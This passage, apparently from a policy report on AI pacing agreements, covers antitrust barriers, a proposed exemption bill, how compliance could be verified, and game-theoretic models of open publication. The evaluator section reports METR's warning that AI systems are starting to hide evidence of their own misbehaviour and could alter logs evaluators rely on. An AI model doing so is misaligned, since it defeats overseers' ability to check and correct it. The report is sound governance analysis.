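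Companies have used safety standards as a pretext for blocking competitors before. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the US National Fire Protection Association to vote down plastic pipe, a cheaper competitor, arguing that it was a fire hazard. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and the Supreme Court upheld its victory in 1988.

AI companies are nervous even about sharing information, which should be easier than agreeing to slow down. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how they have dealt with distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on an industrial scale through deceptive accounts. To detect this, the American companies would have to pool clues such as account details and network addresses. Chris Meserole, who heads the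 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it at all. He blamed antitrust law. Companies this cautious about sharing information are unlikely to negotiate a slowdown based only on a lawyer's opinion that it would be legal.

### Ways round the problem

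Companies can ask the authorities about a plan in advance. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which state whether it would challenge the plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues advisory opinions. Both often take months, and a letter binds only the agency that sent it, so it would not have stopped the four consumers from suing. The two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and have yet to issue any for AI security.

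Many antitrust experts would still rather have guidance than a new law. A panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether an agreement to slow down needs special protection. Most members opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance or prompt review letters. One thought the current rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another doubted that, because it would mean weighing safety against competition, which the engineers' case may rule out and which the agencies aren't equipped to do. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. These arguments are more convincing for agreements on testing standards than for agreements on the pace of development. None of the routes offers a company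 much reassurance if a court decides to treat its agreement like price-fixing.

A statutory exemption would settle more. The main proposal is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in July. It would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. The risks include help with biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human oversight, and AI self-improvement that makes any of these likely. A 90-day wait before a new model helps build its successor would fit these terms well.

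The bill attaches several conditions:

- The companies must tell the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division about a delay before it starts, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction.
- If somebody sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their purpose was anything other than safety.
- The attorney general can still ask a court to stop the agreement if it is likely to increase the risks overall.

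The Justice Department does not have to approve a delay, and the bill doesn't limit how long it may last. The notices would stay secret, so customers and smaller competitors might learn of a slowdown only from its effects, which would make it hard to challenge.

An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would require notice to the FTC as well. The companies would lose their protection if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive, whereas under the Senate bill the government has to persuade a court. The House version is safer for the public if the agencies are competent and fair, but companies could hardly plan a year-long slowdown around a protection that an official might withdraw.

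An article in Just Security cites a cybersecurity law as a precedent for the exemption. In 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law did not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but companies remained nervous, and Congress exempted such sharing in 2015. The article is not neutral, because it comes from people who helped develop the AI proposal and support the bill. The precedent also covers only half of what they want, since the 2015 law let companies exchange information and help but did not address agreements to hold back products.

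An antitrust exemption lets companies make an agreement but gives them no reason to keep it. In an assurance game permission might be enough, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to penalize companies that break the agreement. Companies could perhaps write a penalty into a contract once the agreement was lawful. A limit set by government avoids both the antitrust problem and the enforcement problem, because obeying a law isn't an agreement with competitors, and the government can fine companies that don't obey. Companies can lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court protects joint appeals to government, including those for rules that would reduce competition. Amodei's November proposal takes this route.

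### The fight over an exemption

The Trump administration was skeptical of the idea. On September 15, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulation. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's response in its headline and describes the companies' approaches to Congress and regulators.

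Congress had been more willing. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. In July, senators introduced their own bill and presented it as a defence against China. Their press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), is about espionage and distillation. Countering these is popular, but the bill would also permit a slowdown that many of its likely supporters oppose. Support for the exemption before September is therefore poor evidence of support for pacing.

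### Who gains from a slowdown

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would end up writing its own rules.

Companies can profit from a joint slowdown even if AI is perfectly safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each spend $20 billion a year on better models, mostly to stop customers from moving to the other. If they agree to spend $10 billion each, both save $10 billion a year without losing customers, but the customers get models that improve more slowly. The American carmakers were in much the same position, because pollution controls cost money and sold few cars. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this motive, because development is free in it and slowing down always lowers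 profit. A company that proposes a joint slowdown may therefore not be giving anything up, unlike one that slows down alone.

A slowdown can also lock in today's ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was preparing to go public, expected to tell investors of a possible market worth $30 trillion, and had just reported two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but he objects that each part of the plan happens to help Anthropic, that Anthropic can revise its own commitments when they become inconvenient, and that the rules it wants for everybody are those it already follows. He would rather see the FTC use its existing powers to hold companies liable for harm. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was blunter and alleged bad faith when the employees'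 letter came out in July. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

Sinofsky's charge is the easiest to answer. If one company stops, the others keep racing, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each delayed some work on their own, at some disadvantage to themselves. The point about profit is harder to answer, because a sincere company and a greedy one would ask for the same exemption. Their statements and past conduct can't fully distinguish them, but the terms they accept are better evidence.

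Suppose a leader's capability is 100, a follower's is 80, and each gains 20 a year. If a rule halves everyone's speed, they will be at 120 and 100 after two years, so the leader keeps its 20-point lead. If the rule instead caps everyone at 110 in the first year and 120 in the second, the follower can continue at full speed and both will be at 120 after two years. The frontier moves at the same rate under both rules, so a leader that wants only safety should be willing to accept either, but one that wants to protect its position will insist on the first.

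OpenAI's proposed ceiling resembles the second rule. Amodei's waiting period is closer to the first if followers have to wait as long as leaders do, though Congress could exempt companies that are well behind. Critics who fear a cartel would do better to demand this exemption than to reject every limit. The exemption would reduce safety only slightly as long as most of the danger comes from the most advanced systems.

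The objection is also weaker against a law than against a private agreement. Lobbyists can distort a law, but legislators debate it in public, and courts and later governments can correct it. Under the Senate bill, the companies themselves would choose the limit, how long it lasts and who joins, and then notify the government in secret.

### What outsiders can check

Whoever sets the limit, rivals have to know that the others are keeping it, because hidden progress undermines restraint. What an inspector must look at depends on the rule:

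| Rule | What the inspector needs | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new model for research | Records of which models staff and AI agents used | Call the model a minor update, or the research safety work |
| Limit on computing power for capability research | The division of chips among projects | Mislabel projects, or rent chips elsewhere |
| Ceiling on capability | Tests of unreleased models | Test a model before its final training or without its best tools |
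| Pause in large training runs | Activity in the data centres | Split a run into parts, or keep improving existing models |

Reports on computing power are attractive because large training runs are hard to hide and the computing they use is easy to calculate. A company with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and busy 40% of the time, performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. It could exceed a limit of 10^26 operations per training run in 29 days. Quarterly reports would therefore come too late, and even monthly ones would leave little time to react.

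Such reports show how much computing a company does, but not what it learns. If its methods become twice as efficient, 10^26 operations will train a model that used to need 2 × 10^26. A company could also report capability research as safety work. In Gan's model, a 5% limit on capability research would lose about a third of its effect if each company hid another 5% of its computing power this way, and readers of the reports would not notice.

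Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, can detect misleading labels of that kind. They can ask a researcher what an experiment is for, read internal messages and learn about a new model months before its release. They are also the best way to confirm that a company has slowed down, which matters because OpenAI's rivals did not hear of its September pause until two months later. An audit periodically reviews past records. It costs less and can check things such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it would usually reveal a secret speed-up only after the company had gained its advantage.

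The US government's arrangements are weaker than either for this purpose. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, observe that the order doesn't mention testing. Access just before release also wouldn't show how long the developer had been using the model internally. Several companies might be willing to offer more time, but each would fear losing ground if it did so alone. Just Security warns that antitrust law might stop them from agreeing to do it together.

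### Anthropic's evaluators so far

Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. That arrangement is too recent to judge, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and that Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, had reviewed Anthropic's work before. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, and it gave METR unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The reviewers still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and a company determined to mislead them could probably have done so.

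In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of another Anthropic report that dealt with AI automating research, the danger most relevant to pacing. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version as its updated review anticipated, so outside review can affect more than a company's image. In September, METR also published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before release. This work concerned the safety of particular models. Nobody has yet shown in public that evaluators can also check whether a company is keeping to an agreed speed.

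In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR stated that it had not meant to claim to have audited anyone or to be providing meaningful oversight. Karpf doubts that embedding evaluators would provide such oversight either. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn far less, Karpf expects the good ones to apply for those jobs, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He thinks a likelier parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and no power that Anthropic couldn't take away.

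The comparison with Enron is a fair warning that money can influence an evaluator, but it assumes that evaluators report mainly to the public. In a pacing agreement, their audience would also include rival companies, which would have strong reason to distrust a favorable report on a competitor. Those rivals could insist on choosing the evaluators, rotating them among companies and paying them from a common fund. A law could also make it illegal to dismiss an evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

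Evaluators who work in several companies create legal and security problems. Coordinating through a go-between still counts as coordination under antitrust law, so an evaluator could safely tell the other companies whether Anthropic had kept to the limit, but not what Anthropic planned to train next. Evaluators are also a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen its key to public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. A spy might find it easier to break into a small non-profit with access to every leading company than to break into each company. METR has also warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and such systems could alter the logs that evaluators depend on.

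### Companies outside the agreement

Even the largest American companies don't all belong to the same groups. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories of the September accord. The Frontier Model Forum includes Amazon and Microsoft but not SpaceXAI or any start-ups. Meta would be an awkward member of any pacing agreement. Its chief scientist signed the employees' letter on pacing, but The Next Web reports that on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said rivals' talk was full of "doom" and that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". A national law would bind Meta without its consent, but a private agreement could not, and members who tried to force Meta to join by cutting off its chips or computing services would risk a lawsuit over a boycott.

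American law does not bind developers in China. In response to the employees' letter, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American laboratories slowed down. Many Chinese developers also release open weights, so users can cheaply train away a model's refusals and run it without a provider monitoring for misuse. An American slowdown could therefore leave the most capable systems with the people least bound by safety rules.

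How soon that would happen depends on the lead, which Meserole puts at four to six months. Suppose it is six months and outsiders continue at full speed. If the Americans stop completely, the outsiders catch up in six months. If the Americans slow to half speed, they stay ahead for 12 months, and at 80% of full speed they stay ahead for 30. In each case, the Americans have lost six months of progress by the time the outsiders catch up. They can spread that delay over a shorter or longer period, but any further delay would put them behind.

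The savings may be larger than they look if, as in Gan's model of two countries, outsiders slow down when they have less left to copy. Anything that makes copying harder also lengthens the lead. American companies could release their strongest models only to trusted partners at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But distillation needs access to just one good model, so restricting release fails if a single company sells to everyone. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its model Kimi K3.

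A joint delay in selling new models can lengthen the American lead, while a joint delay in building them uses it up. A company could delay both, and use the time it gained by withholding its model from competitors to work on safety. Antitrust law treats both kinds of delay the same way, because each restricts what customers can buy.

Export controls on chips are the other way to protect the lead. Amodei wants to keep them in place during a slowdown, and Senator Banks got a measure into the Senate's defence bill that would write the existing limits into law, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). A UN scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, as Tanner and colleagues report. That five-to-one advantage gives American companies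 room to slow down, but Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite it, so chips only partly explain who is ahead. Controls also make it harder to build trust with China. Banks describes his measure as a way to win a race with the Chinese Communist Party, and the Chinese government may conclude from this that an American offer to slow down is a trick.

Talks between the United States and China have produced little that would limit speed. At a state visit in September, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that frightens both sides can make restraint possible, so a hotline could help by informing both of accidents. But it doesn't let either side see how fast the other is developing AI. Meanwhile, the two countries are building separate institutions. China has persuaded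 29 countries to sign up to a World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States has won the support of 34 other countries for a statement in favour of growth.

An American agreement doesn't have to wait for a Chinese one, provided it states when it ends. Members could promise to hold back until an outsider comes within, say, three months of them. If they started with a six-month lead, they could delay for about three months, or longer if copying slows down, and still have a three-month lead in case the talks failed. Such a clause needs a reliable measure of the outsider's progress. When developers publish their weights, anybody can measure their progress by testing the model. A developer that stopped publishing could get much closer before the Americans noticed.

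## Models of openness: when publishing speeds a race and when it slows one

When developers publish their weights, outsiders can measure their progress, but rivals can also build on their work. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is an early analysis of what this does to a race. Bostrom, a philosopher who also helped write *Racing to the Precipice*, treats openness as several separate choices and judges them differently:

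| What a developer is open about | Main effects | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Spreads the benefits sooner, but brings rivals closer together | Good in the near term, risky close to advanced AI |
| Safety techniques | Lets outsiders improve and use them | Good, if it reveals little else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Helps society prepare, but may intensify the race | Mixed |
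| Goals, values and governance | Builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims | Generally good |

He draws no separate conclusion about publishing data. But he expects the remaining differences between rivals to come from data and computing power once everyone has the same algorithms, so publishing data too would presumably narrow the gap further.

Bostrom thinks a developer that chooses to publish more of its basic research probably speeds up progress. The effect of forcing every developer to publish is less clear, because companies would duplicate less of one another's work but might invest less if they couldn't keep the profits from their discoveries. He expects a bit more openness to have only a modest effect on the date of advanced AI. He worries more about how close together the leading developers will be when they reach it.

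### A smaller lead leaves less time for safety

Some safety work may be possible only once an AI system is otherwise finished. Bostrom imagines that this work takes six months. Suppose the leader will finish its system in month 24 and its rival in month 36. The leader then publishes its methods, which lets the rival finish in month 27.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Leader finishes its system | Month 24 | Month 24 |
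| Leader finishes six months of safety work | Month 30 | Month 30 |
| Rival finishes, with no safety work | Month 36 | Month 27 |
| If the leader does all the safety work | It is first by 6 months | It is second by 3 months |

Suppose also that a system with no safety work has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, and that each month of safety work lowers that chance by 5 percentage points. Before publication, the leader can do all six months of safety work and release its system at a risk of 10%. After publication, it can do just under three months and still release first, at a risk of about 25%. If it does all six, the rival releases first, at a risk of 40%.

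Safety measures can also reduce an AI's performance. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer that is far ahead can accept this handicap for a while and look for a better method, but one with a close rival may lose its lead. Publication also brings more developers near the frontier, and one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

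All this assumes that the rival won't slow down. If a common rule made both developers do six months of safety work, the leader would still finish first, in month 30 against the rival's month 33, at a risk of 10%. A smaller lead can even make restraint easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits for its rival only if its lead is small enough, so publication could bring two firms close enough together for both to keep pace with safety.

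Closing the gap can also lead a rival to take fewer risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a very hostile and fairly capable laggard cuts corners on safety while it is behind, but a weak one does not. Publication could therefore reduce the danger by helping a capable laggard catch up, or increase it by giving a weak one a chance of winning.

### Sharing the benefits

Openness might also weaken the motive to race. Bostrom argues that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits of a rival's success. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this corresponds to lower enmity. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so publication makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. If publication cut the lead from 12 months to 3, enmity would have to fall by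 more than 75%, for example from 0.8 to below 0.2.

Publishing today's research is unlikely to achieve this by itself, because rivals need to believe that the developer will also share its most valuable systems later. Bostrom points out that this need conflicts with another strategy, which is to publish while advanced AI is still far off and stop when the race becomes dangerous. That strategy would avoid most of the harm from a close finish, since the early findings would have spread by then anyway. But if everyone knows the developer can stop publishing, rivals can't take its openness as a promise to share later.

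Another argument for openness is that it keeps a small group from monopolising AI. Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but it doesn't necessarily spread influence evenly. If everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, often existing governments and wealthy companies. If computing power is plentiful and only one last idea is missing, a small group could add that idea to what others have published and take the lead.

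Having many AI systems does not guarantee that they will keep one another in check, because developers who build on the same published code may copy the same flaw, and their systems could then fail together. It is also harder to agree on limits when more developers have advanced AI. Bostrom tentatively concludes that the political effects of a closer race, on balance, increase the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future.

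### Present and future people

The case for openness is stronger for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Bostrom notes that almost 1% of them die each year, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of them, and a disaster would kill everyone, then delaying it by a year would cause about as many expected deaths among people alive today as raising the risk of disaster by one percentage point.

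By that measure, the six months of safety work in the example are well worth it even for the present generation, because the delay loses them about half a percentage point and lowers the risk by 30 points. A ten-year delay that lowered the risk by only 5 points would harm present people more than it helped them. Someone who gives future generations equal weight could still favour that delay, because extinction would prevent all of their lives too.

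Publication is therefore good for present people if it brings the benefits of AI a year sooner and adds less than about one percentage point of risk. For someone who counts future people equally, getting the benefits a year sooner matters little, and almost any added risk of extinction is too much. The added risk from a smaller lead also easily outweighs a modest gain in speed. In the example, a smaller lead raised the risk from 10% to 25%.

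### If everyone published everything at once

Gan's paper on prizes and shared hazard reaches the opposite conclusion about capability publication, but for a more extreme case. In the baseline, three companies race because each wants the prize for commercial leadership and ignores some of the danger it creates. Gan then supposes that every company publishes all its capability findings immediately, so all three share one frontier.

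When any discovery moves all three companies forward together, they arrive at the same time, and each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize whatever it does. Because they no longer compete for the prize, a company needs only a 0.75% cut in cumulative hazard to accept a month's delay, down from 8.25%, even if the companies still work separately.

Sharing the frontier lowers this threshold further, to 0.25%. When companies work separately, one that delays its own arrival by a month bears the full 0.25% loss from waiting but removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove. On a shared frontier, the same cut in its research delays everyone by a third of a month. This removes the same amount of hazard, but the company loses only a third as much from waiting. The delay is therefore worthwhile whenever *V*, the reduction in hazard from a month's joint delay, is at least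 0.25%, the same condition as under the common rule.

The payoffs show this more directly. If *z* is the average share of computing power that the companies spend on capability research, each company's expected payoff is

exp(−*H*(*z*)) × exp(−*rT*(*z*)) × 2,

where *H* is the cumulative hazard, *r* the discount rate and *T* the length of the takeoff period. The 2 is, as before, a company's expected payoff if there is no disaster. Every company has the same payoff, and it depends only on the average, so the pace that is best for one is best for all. Research falls to 0.06% of computing power, as under the common rule, whereas removing the contest alone would leave it at 0.33%. The result determines only the average, so one company could use 0.18% and the others nothing.

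Bostrom and Gan disagree less than they seem to, because they consider different cases. In the example based on Bostrom, publication shrinks the lead to three months, but either developer can still win by hurrying. In Gan's case, nobody can get ahead. A company that publishes only some of its findings, or publishes them late, may speed up the race as Bostrom describes without getting the slowdown Gan describes.

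Gan notes that a release lag restores part of the contest, much as the deployment lag weakens restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose two companies publish immediately and the third publishes three months late, which lets it arrive three months before them. With the baseline odds, the third company's chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to about 38.5%, and its expected payoff if there is no disaster rises by about 8%.

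Private research is a bigger problem, because Gan assumes that companies publish but doesn't explain why they would. A company does best if its rivals publish everything while it keeps its own findings secret. Somebody would have to enforce publication, as with a speed limit, and an inspector may find it harder to spot an unpublished idea than a large training run. Gan also assumes that every company has the same computing power, but in practice a company with more chips could use a shared discovery sooner.

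Gan also leaves out foreign readers. A foreign developer could use the published findings without publishing its own, which would use up the lead that gives American companies time to slow down. Sharing findings only among domestic companies would require them to keep one another's secrets, and antitrust law may discourage competitors from exchanging research plans in private.

How much publication helps a foreign rival depends on how soon it would have got the same capability anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, estimates this for the release of a finished model. Sophisticated adversaries can steal the model, train on its outputs or find a substitute, which takes about 1.05 years on average in the paper's baseline. Defenders, such as software maintainers, take about 1.43 years. Without a release, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have the model or a substitute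 after one year. An immediate release would give access to the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders, who would otherwise still lack it at that point.

Releasing a model helps unskilled attackers the most, because they have few other ways to get one like it. Commey's rates are assumptions, and Commey studies misuse rather than racing. But withholding research from a foreign developer likewise gains time only until that developer steals or rediscovers the findings.

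### Who would choose to open their models

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) asks when competing teams would voluntarily open their models. The teams can be companies or countries, and each has its own starting position in the race. A team that opens its model gains outside contributions and a better reputation, which helps it recruit, but its rivals also learn from the model. Each team's payoff is its own progress minus its best rival's, so a team opens its model only if doing so adds more to its own progress than to its best rival's.

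Suppose, with invented numbers, that teams A, B and C are at 100, 95 and 90. If A opens its model completely, it gains 5, B gains 3 and C gains 12. A can also open part of it, for example by releasing the weights but not the training methods, and everyone's gains then shrink in proportion. If B and C stay closed, the results are:

| How far A opens | A | B | C | A's lead over its best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
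| Not at all | 100 | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| 56% | 102.8 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 6.1 |
| 70% | 103.5 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 5.1 |
| Completely | 105 | 98 | 102 | 3 |

If A must choose between opening completely and staying closed, it stays closed. If it can open partly, it opens until C catches up with B. If A opened further, C would become its best rival and would gain more from the openness than A would.

A team that is behind has more reason to open its model. If C opens its model and gains 5, A may gain only 1, because A already knows most of what C knows. C then trails A by 6 instead of 10. Mladenovic and colleagues therefore expect weaker teams to be the most likely to open when every team is closed.

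In their model, when teams can open partially, there is always at least one stable set of choices, or Nash equilibrium, in which no team chooses at random. When teams must open completely or not at all, it is NP-hard to determine whether any equilibrium exists besides the one where everyone stays closed. No known method for this stays fast as the number of teams grows, though standard software can solve the problem for a few teams.

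Gan's result depends on the leader publishing too. If only the weaker teams publish, the leader can read their work and keep its own findings private. Mladenovic and colleagues also leave out the danger of a disaster and treat the outcome with the most total scientific progress as the best for society, so a policy that succeeds by their measure could make the race faster and more dangerous.

Mladenovic and colleagues apply the model to the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source developers from some of its requirements. This lowers their compliance costs, and they can spend the savings on research. The researchers welcome the exemptions but object that they don't account for each team's position in the race. In the example, team C would open without an exemption, while team A would need one worth more than 3.1 points of progress to open completely. A flat exemption could therefore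 mostly reward teams that would have opened anyway.

The definition of open source matters too. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a matter of degree, because developers can offer partly open models that don't meet the legal threshold. If the threshold were 70% in the example, an exemption worth slightly more than 1 point would be enough to move A from 56% to 70%, but no further. The AI Act's exemption for general-purpose models excludes those classed as posing a systemic risk, so it gives the leading companies little reason to open their strongest models.

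### Technology in return for restraint

A leader could also offer its technology to one rival in exchange for that rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this bargain between two states racing towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives the winner a lasting advantage. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which makes a similar bargain when it helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't using it to build weapons.

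Research in the model costs money, succeeds at random and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race starts again. The leader can be certain it will win and no longer has to fear the laggard's accidents. The laggard steadily receives technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for research.

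The size of the gap between leader and laggard can determine whether this bargain works. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain holds if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing because the leader will probably win anyway. Higher stakes can make a bargain possible, since a leader with more to lose will share discoveries to avoid a race even against a weaker rival.

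A leader could instead pay its rival money to stop doing research, but the rival may refuse because it expects the payments to end. Without research, it would fall further behind until the leader no longer needed to pay it. Sharing older technology keeps the rival close enough to threaten to race again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honor the deal.

Stafford and Trager also find cases in which the bargain holds even though the leader can't detect secret research. The laggard has no incentive to cheat if transformative AI is far off or accidents would be harmful enough. When it does have an incentive, the leader foresees this and won't share. Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union originally wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without them demanded civilian nuclear technology in return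 for agreeing not to build their own. Some evidence suggests that civilian help also made recipients more likely to seek weapons, so sharing technology can strengthen a rival it is meant to restrain.

Companies would find the bargain harder to use. A leader that gave a competitor technology in return for the competitor abandoning its most advanced research could face an antitrust case, and a leader with several competitors would have to satisfy all of them. Even a successful bargain might not slow progress at the frontier, because the leader in the model keeps doing research at full speed. The leader would have less need to hurry, but it would still have to choose to slow down.

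### Publishing only safety work

Developers could avoid much of the danger of openness by publishing only their safety work. Bostrom gives two reasons to think that outsiders are especially useful in safety work. A company can fool itself more easily about its system's safety than about its capabilities, because it gets less objective feedback about safety. Outsiders also have less to gain from improving the company's product, so more of their effort may go into safety.

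The forum essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* predicts that governments will take over the race. It proposes that they publish the code, training procedures and tests they use to make AI follow its developers' intentions, but keep their methods for making it more capable secret. A rival that used the published methods would be less likely to lose control of its AI, and the essay argues that the publisher would give up almost none of its lead.

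Suppose the leader in the earlier example publishes its safety findings as it goes, and the rival can use half of them immediately. By month 27 the leader has done three months of safety work, which is worth a month and a half to the rival. If the rival then goes first, the risk of disaster is 32.5% instead of 40%.

The main objection is that safety methods can also raise capability. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The essay accepts this but replies that some methods raise capability more than others. It argues that monitoring systems, safety tests and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings mostly improve safety, and that developers can try to remove sensitive details from other work before publishing it. Removing those details makes the work harder to reproduce, and sometimes they can't be separated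 from the rest.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) distinguishes the risk that safety research might advance the capability frontier for everyone from the risk that it might help one rival catch up with another. A leader worried about its position has reason to fear a rival catching up even if the frontier doesn't move. For someone worried about the speed of AI, an advance in the frontier is a reason for concern even if both rivals gain equally, and that person may object to the research whether or not anyone publishes it.

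Even a method that doesn't improve capability can lead developers to take more risks, just as the companies in Gan's model sped up when safety research improved. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that human feedback training may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, models. The research group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of a model of this effect. Its post *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes how a safety breakthrough can reach every developer and still leave their systems as risky as before.

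Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of performance adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk of disaster, and that competing companies build systems with a performance of 50, so the risk is 20%. A published safety method then halves the risk per unit, to 0.2 points. If the companies stay at 50, the risk falls to 10%. If they use the improvement to push performance to 100, the risk is 20% again. But if nobody can yet build a system above 60, the risk can't exceed 12%.

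In this model, a safety method therefore helps most when companies are already building the most powerful systems they can. If they are holding back out of caution, a small improvement may only encourage them to go further, and only a large one is sure to reduce the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that even modest safety advances tend to reduce the risk between very hostile rivals, but that larger ones are needed when rivals are less hostile. In the example, a common rule limiting performance to 50 would let everyone keep the full benefit of the published method.

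## What publication and open release have done in practice

In the spring of 1939, a few physicists tried to persuade competing laboratories in several countries to stop publishing a dangerous line of research. They failed that year but largely succeeded in 1940, without a government order. AI developers have since tried many mixtures of openness and secrecy, but it is hard to tell from their record whether a publication caused the developments that followed it.

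### The fission secret

In December 1938, scientists discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further atoms, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep Nazi Germany from learning whether it did. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on the participants' papers, Szilard raised the idea with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who thought a chain reaction unlikely and replied "Nuts!"

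In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also studying whether fission releases neutrons, and said he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. No cable had arrived by March, when Joliot's team published its finding that fission does release them. Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing independently and had just asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers back.

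At the end of March, Szilard's friends sent Joliot's team in Paris a well-designed proposal. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, which would record who had discovered what and when but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive copies privately. Leading British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. Joliot's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, and then said it would publish.

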